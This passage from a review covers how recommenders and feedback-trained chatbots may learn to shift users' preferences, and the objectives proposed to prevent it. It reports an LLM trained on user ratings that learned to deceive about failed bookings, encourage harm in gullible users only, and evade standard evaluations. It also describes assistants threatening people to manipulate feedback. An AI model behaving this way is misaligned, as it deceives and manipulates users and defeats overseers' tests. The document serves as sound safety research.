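In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off. For about seven weeks in 2023, they paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to keep to either the ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving to the ranked feed also shifted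 a combined index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among the 3,759 who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because people who turn off the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found through it. The ranked feed showed people more conservative posts, and those who were new to it began following conservative activists. Their explanation is plausible and would help explain the earlier null results. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure.

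A third approach is to leave the platform's ranking in place and rearrange its output. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X with a browser extension in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. On a 100-degree scale, feelings towards the other party became about 2 degrees warmer in the first group and about 2 degrees colder in the second.

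So a feed can change how people feel about their opponents within a week. But here the researchers wrote the ranking rule themselves, and no system had learned to produce the effect.

### Whether a system learned to cause the change

To show that a recommender has learned to change its users, researchers would have to show that it chose items because of their effect on later preferences. The feed experiments compare what people saw, so they can't show why the ranking selected it. The measured effect on attitudes would be the same whether X's ranking favoured conservative posts because they attract replies today, because of the owner's preferences, or because they make users more engaged next month.

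Immediate engagement is the simplest explanation for much of what the audits found. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people say they want. But Twitter's ranking at the time relied on predictions of how a user would respond to a given tweet, such as by replying or lingering on it. Such a system can amplify hostile tweets just because people react to them.

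Reactions can also start a feedback loop without any planning. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed broadly matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the ranking amplified were negatively correlated with users' own values, at −0.15, and the mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

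Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, and that the ranking algorithm then shows them more such posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They note that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. If this explanation is right, users' feeds would move away from their values even if the users never changed.

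A lasting rise in clicks can also occur without a preference shift. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary change to a feed can give the recommender data about tastes it had never tested. Suppose the user in the gardening example had always enjoyed political videos but had rarely seen one. After showing them to her for a week, the recommender would learn to keep doing so, and her clicks would stay higher even though her preferences hadn't changed.

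Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition suggests a better test, which is to train the same recommender with and without the link from recommendations to preferences. This is easy in a simulation but impossible with real people, though a platform could approximate it by comparing a long-horizon recommender with a short-horizon one. It would be suspicious if the long-horizon system kept showing people items they rarely clicked on, well after it had enough data to predict this, and those people then clicked more on other items. Ordinary exploration could explain the first few such items, and an effort to vary recommendations might explain some of the rest. No public study seems to have run this comparison on a real platform.

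Recommenders also may not benefit from making users more hostile in particular. In a 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and that adding or demoting them had no significant effect on how much people used X. But political posts of all kinds got more engagement than non-political ones, so a recommender might gain more from making people interested in politics than from making them angry about it.

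Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions this leaves them better off, even though they see less content. But the strategy requires people to notice the influence, and in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

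### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Language models can learn from their users' reactions in much the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, to get positive ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, other language models rated its replies as the users would, and training made highly rated replies more likely.

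Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. When users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model learned to give it. When a ticket booking failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

In the setting closest to a preference shift, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulated users who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. As in the gardening example, the model first changed what the user did and then collected the reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The other settings mostly involved pleasing or deceiving users, which didn't require changing what they wanted.

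In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice. A small minority is enough to produce this behavior because the model can treat users differently. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. Giving it to everyone would earn an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn not to. A model that can recognize the susceptible users can encourage only them, earning the +1 and avoiding the −1. The users' backgrounds contained hints about who was gullible, but the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed those hints.

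Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training. A test that samples ordinary conversations will mostly sample those with the 98% of users who aren't susceptible.

Neither of the main remedies tested was reliable. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

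The findings held for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that only a few real people would have to behave like the susceptible users for the results to matter. Their argument seems reasonable for flattery and false reassurance, which plenty of people reward. It is less clear for users who enjoy a harmful habit and credit the chatbot for it.

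Their evidence on longer horizons is inconclusive. Most of the training covered only one or two exchanges. When they extended it to as many as ten, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but training was also unstable, so they suspect that the algorithm was too weak to make use of the extra exchanges. They did not test a chatbot that remembers its users for months, which would have far more opportunity to change what those users want.

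## What counts as benefit when preferences can be changed

A reward for beneficial influence needs a standard of benefit, which is usually what the influencee wants. But an influencer may be able to change those wants. Suppose both gates in the wall are open, and the influencee values going through at 1 and staying outside at 0. The influencer shuts the gates and persuades the influencee to enjoy staying outside, which it now values at 2. The influencee has gained 1 by its new preferences but lost 1 by its old ones, so a value-based influence reward would be +1 or −1 depending on which preferences the designer used.

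Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested how easily a conversation can change people's standards. Fifty-three people rated acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Both changes were still present two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with a neutral chatbot, which people found as convincing as the persuasive one.

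Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. This chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction, so some of the change might have happened without it. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled this out, but the study was small and its participants were mostly young.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapted the standard model of reinforcement learning to this problem. The standard model has one fixed reward function. In theirs, the person has a state of mind θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R(a; θ) is the reward for the system's action a as judged by someone in that state of mind. (It can also depend on the situation, s.) The system's action affects both what happens and how the person will judge it:

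T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the next situation is s′ and the next state of mind is θ′. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original preferences. He judges the two actions as follows.

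| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's changed preferences | −100 | +100 |

### Eight ways to judge the system

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies each one to Bob over three steps, starting from his original preferences. Here θₜ is Bob's state of mind at step t, θ₀ is his first, and θ_H is his last. The symbol θₜ⁰ is the state of mind he would have had at step t if the system had always done nothing.

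| Preferences that count | What the system maximizes | Score for doing nothing | Score for influencing Bob | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current ones at each step | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | 30 | 100 | Influence |
| Final | Σ R(aₜ; θ_H) | 30 | 300 | Influence |
| Initial | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Those he would have had without the system | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ⁰) | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Current, with a ban on altering how they develop | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ), under the ban | 30 | Not allowed | Nothing |
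| Current, looking one step ahead | R(aₜ; θₜ) | 10 | −100 | Nothing |
| One set that the designer picks, θ* | Σ R(aₜ; θ*) | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on θ* |
| Every set he could reach (ParetoUD) | Σ R(aₜ; θ), no lower than for doing nothing by any θ | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Nothing |

If each outcome is judged by Bob's preferences at the time, the system is rewarded for turning him into a conspiracy theorist, because two later rewards of 100 outweigh the initial loss. Judging every outcome by his final preferences ignores his original objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble these objectives. A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement counts each click according to the user's preferences at the time. Chatbot training often relies on people who rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a high rating by flattering or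 misleading the rater.

Most of the other objectives leave Bob alone, which seems right. But the same numbers can describe Diana, who is tired and on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has some energy, she rates it at +100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Every objective that leaves Bob alone also keeps the trainer from nudging Diana, unless the designer has picked a different θ* for each person.

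Judging by initial preferences has other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one. If he changed his mind, it would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates each step at −10. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the system has the same result.

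Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious objective. It accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. It then rules out any acceptable policy if another would be rated higher in one state of mind and no lower in the rest. ParetoUD can allow influence, such as a lesson that a pupil values slightly beforehand and greatly afterwards. But a single reachable state of mind is enough to block a policy, even if only manipulation could produce that state. If Bob would enjoy a science programme now, but as a conspiracy theorist would rate it below being shown nothing, the system couldn't show it to him. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in many real cases.

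Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. A few toy examples can't prove that no good objective exists, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For instance, Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and not everyone would say the system wronged him by helping.

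The comparison between Bob and Diana is stronger evidence, because any objective that uses only these numbers must score the two cases the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false, but they doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

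### Shorter planning horizons

A designer can try to remove the system's reason to change the standard instead of finding the right one. One way is to shorten the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Judged by Bob's current preferences over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and influencing him earns 100H − 200. Influencing him earns more only if H is at least 3, so a horizon of one or two steps gives the system no reason to do it. A short horizon also stops the system from learning any kind of influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out.

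Shortening a system's horizon doesn't stop influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. If Bob's final judgement counts, even one step is enough for the system to be rewarded for converting him, because he approves afterwards. Shorter horizons also make a system less capable of anything that requires planning. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that other parts of training can restore the incentive that a short horizon is meant to remove.

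*MONA* (2025) tries to recover some of the lost foresight. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's approval of steps that look useful for the future. The agent therefore has no reason to carry out a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. This reduces reward gaming over many steps but not within a single step. It also makes the overseer's judgement the standard of benefit. If the overseer is also the person the system serves, one flattering message could still win approval.

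### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but stop the agent from profiting through one causal route. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate, which means that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The agent then chooses the action a that maximizes

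E[ U | a, with Z as it would have been under ā ]

where U is total reward, Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action. The agent gets credit for everything its action does except what it does by changing Z.

For example, suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is blocking it. Shoving the person into the river gives no reward in itself but clears the path, so an ordinary agent does it. Now suppose the designer marks the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as though the person will stay put. Shoving no longer opens the short way in this calculation, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent plans from the person's new position and takes the short way. It has no reason to pull the person out first, because the method removes any reward for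 moving the person into or out of the river.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the toy news site from Krueger and colleagues and marked users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommender was about as accurate. But exposure alone still caused some drift, even when the recommendations were random.

The method therefore removes the motive to change people, but serving them can still have side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. Teng and colleagues showed that a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements could do so. This doesn't contradict the suggestion, because a belief can be stable when nothing is aimed at changing it and still be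 manipulable.

Marking preferences as delicate would not stop the other kinds of harmful influence. An influencer that threatens the influencee with a fine changes the influencee's behavior but not its preferences, so the influencer would still benefit from the threat. The marking would also prevent Diana's trainer from getting any credit for making her more willing to exercise.

In practice, the designer needs a causal diagram, a sensible default and some way to observe or estimate people's states of mind. When the agent acts over more than one step, the quantity it maximizes combines the effects of the chosen action with those of the default. Experiments alone can't measure that quantity, so the designer has to use a simulation or make further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice.

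### What people want to want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that path-specific objectives and the penalty on preference shifts proposed by Carroll and colleagues in 2022 both ignore whether people welcome a change in their preferences. They propose consulting meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

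People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They usually welcome changes that come from learning or experience and object to changes that someone else engineers. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item will change a user and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them make corrections.

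People's wishes about their own preferences could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. The trainer may nudge Diana if she wishes she felt like exercising, but the system must leave Bob alone if he has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score the system's actions and not the change from one state of mind to another. They suggest adding this as an extension.

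The main weakness of relying on meta-preferences is that a system might change them first. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats fast food without guilt and is content with the assistant. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change meta-preferences, but argue that they are more stable than ordinary preferences. How much more stable is an open question. The results of Teng and colleagues give some reason to doubt the claim, though they concern people's judgments of a stranger's conduct rather than of their own desires.

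Asking permission also has drawbacks. Users would have to answer many more questions, and the system would need an accurate model of how each item changes people, which is also what it would need to manipulate them. Ashton and Franklin's proposal is short and includes no experiment.

Kanwal and Tran use similar ideas to limit what a system may do while trying to make someone better off. One limit requires the person to endorse the outcome when looking back. Another caps how far and how fast the person's preferences may diverge from what they would have been under a baseline policy. A third forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.

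The first limit allows the changes to both Bob and Diana, since both approve afterwards. The cap treats them alike if their preferences move equally far. Only the limit on false beliefs treats them differently, and it would not help where the disagreement is about values. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of each limit and the choice of baseline, and they accept that designers still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

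*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, looks at how a change came about. Its instructions for spotting distorted value judgements exclude cases where the chatbot helped a user articulate values they already held, or led them to a different view by correcting a factual mistake. These distinctions are sensible and don't require anyone to rank the old values against the new, but they depend on what shows in the conversation. For example, the instructions treat a user's regret as relevant if the chatbot caused it, but a user whom the chatbot persuaded completely might not express any.

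### Manipulating what another agent learns

With several agents, an influencer can move the standard of benefit without changing what anyone wants. Many assistants learn their reward from what people say and do, so a rival can change an assistant's behaviour by interfering with the person it learns from. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two people who each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. Each person's reward is

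θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of two types, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how much that person values the first type. People know their own θ, but the assistants have to infer it. Each person says which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each.

One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person served by a second assistant withholds honest feedback. That person's best option is to give in, so the second assistant doesn't learn what they want. The threat works like the ones against influencees described earlier, except that its purpose is to control what the second assistant learns.

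The proposed remedy is a shared value prior, an assumption built into the assistants that people want similar things. In this game, the assistants only need to assume that the two people's values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 vaccines of the first type is worth 90θ, making 90 of the second is worth 90(1 − θ), and making 50 of each is worth 50, so 50 of each is best when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. If the two people name different types, their values of θ lie on opposite sides of ½. Since these values are less than 1/18 apart, both must be between 4/9 and 5/9. The assistant can therefore infer from the other person's honest answer that it should make 50 of each, and it would lose this information by silencing that person.

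The information is worth at most 5, because 90 of the preferred type would be worth at least 45 without it. The remedy works here largely because people this similar have almost no conflict of interest. Relying on the assumption when it is false can leave a person much worse off. For two people with θ at 0.9 and 0.1, the assistant would make 50 of each type, worth 50 to its own person, when 90 of the preferred type would have been worth 81.

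In a longer account with the same title, Ward (2022) also proves that manipulation can destroy the evidence about what people want. Suppose a manipulator can make its target behave in any way, and the behaviour it chooses doesn't depend on what the target wants. An observer then learns nothing about the target's reward by watching the target's behaviour. The observer has a similar problem if it can't rule out manipulation, even when there is none. This problem affects any influence reward that estimates the influencee's payoffs from its behaviour.

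Ward lists several drawbacks of the shared value prior. An assistant may gain more from controlling someone than from learning from them, and some manipulation is informative, since a person's response to a threat reveals what they value. An assistant might also interrogate people to get as much information as possible. Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's account, objected that the remedy is temporary at best, because an assistant that has learned all it can about its reward has no further reason to listen and can start manipulating. Ward agreed that this was a problem and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior, but had struggled to think of anything more robust. He suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by having it assume that people's preferences change over time. It would then have a reason to keep listening, but would also have to decide which of a person's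 preferences to serve.
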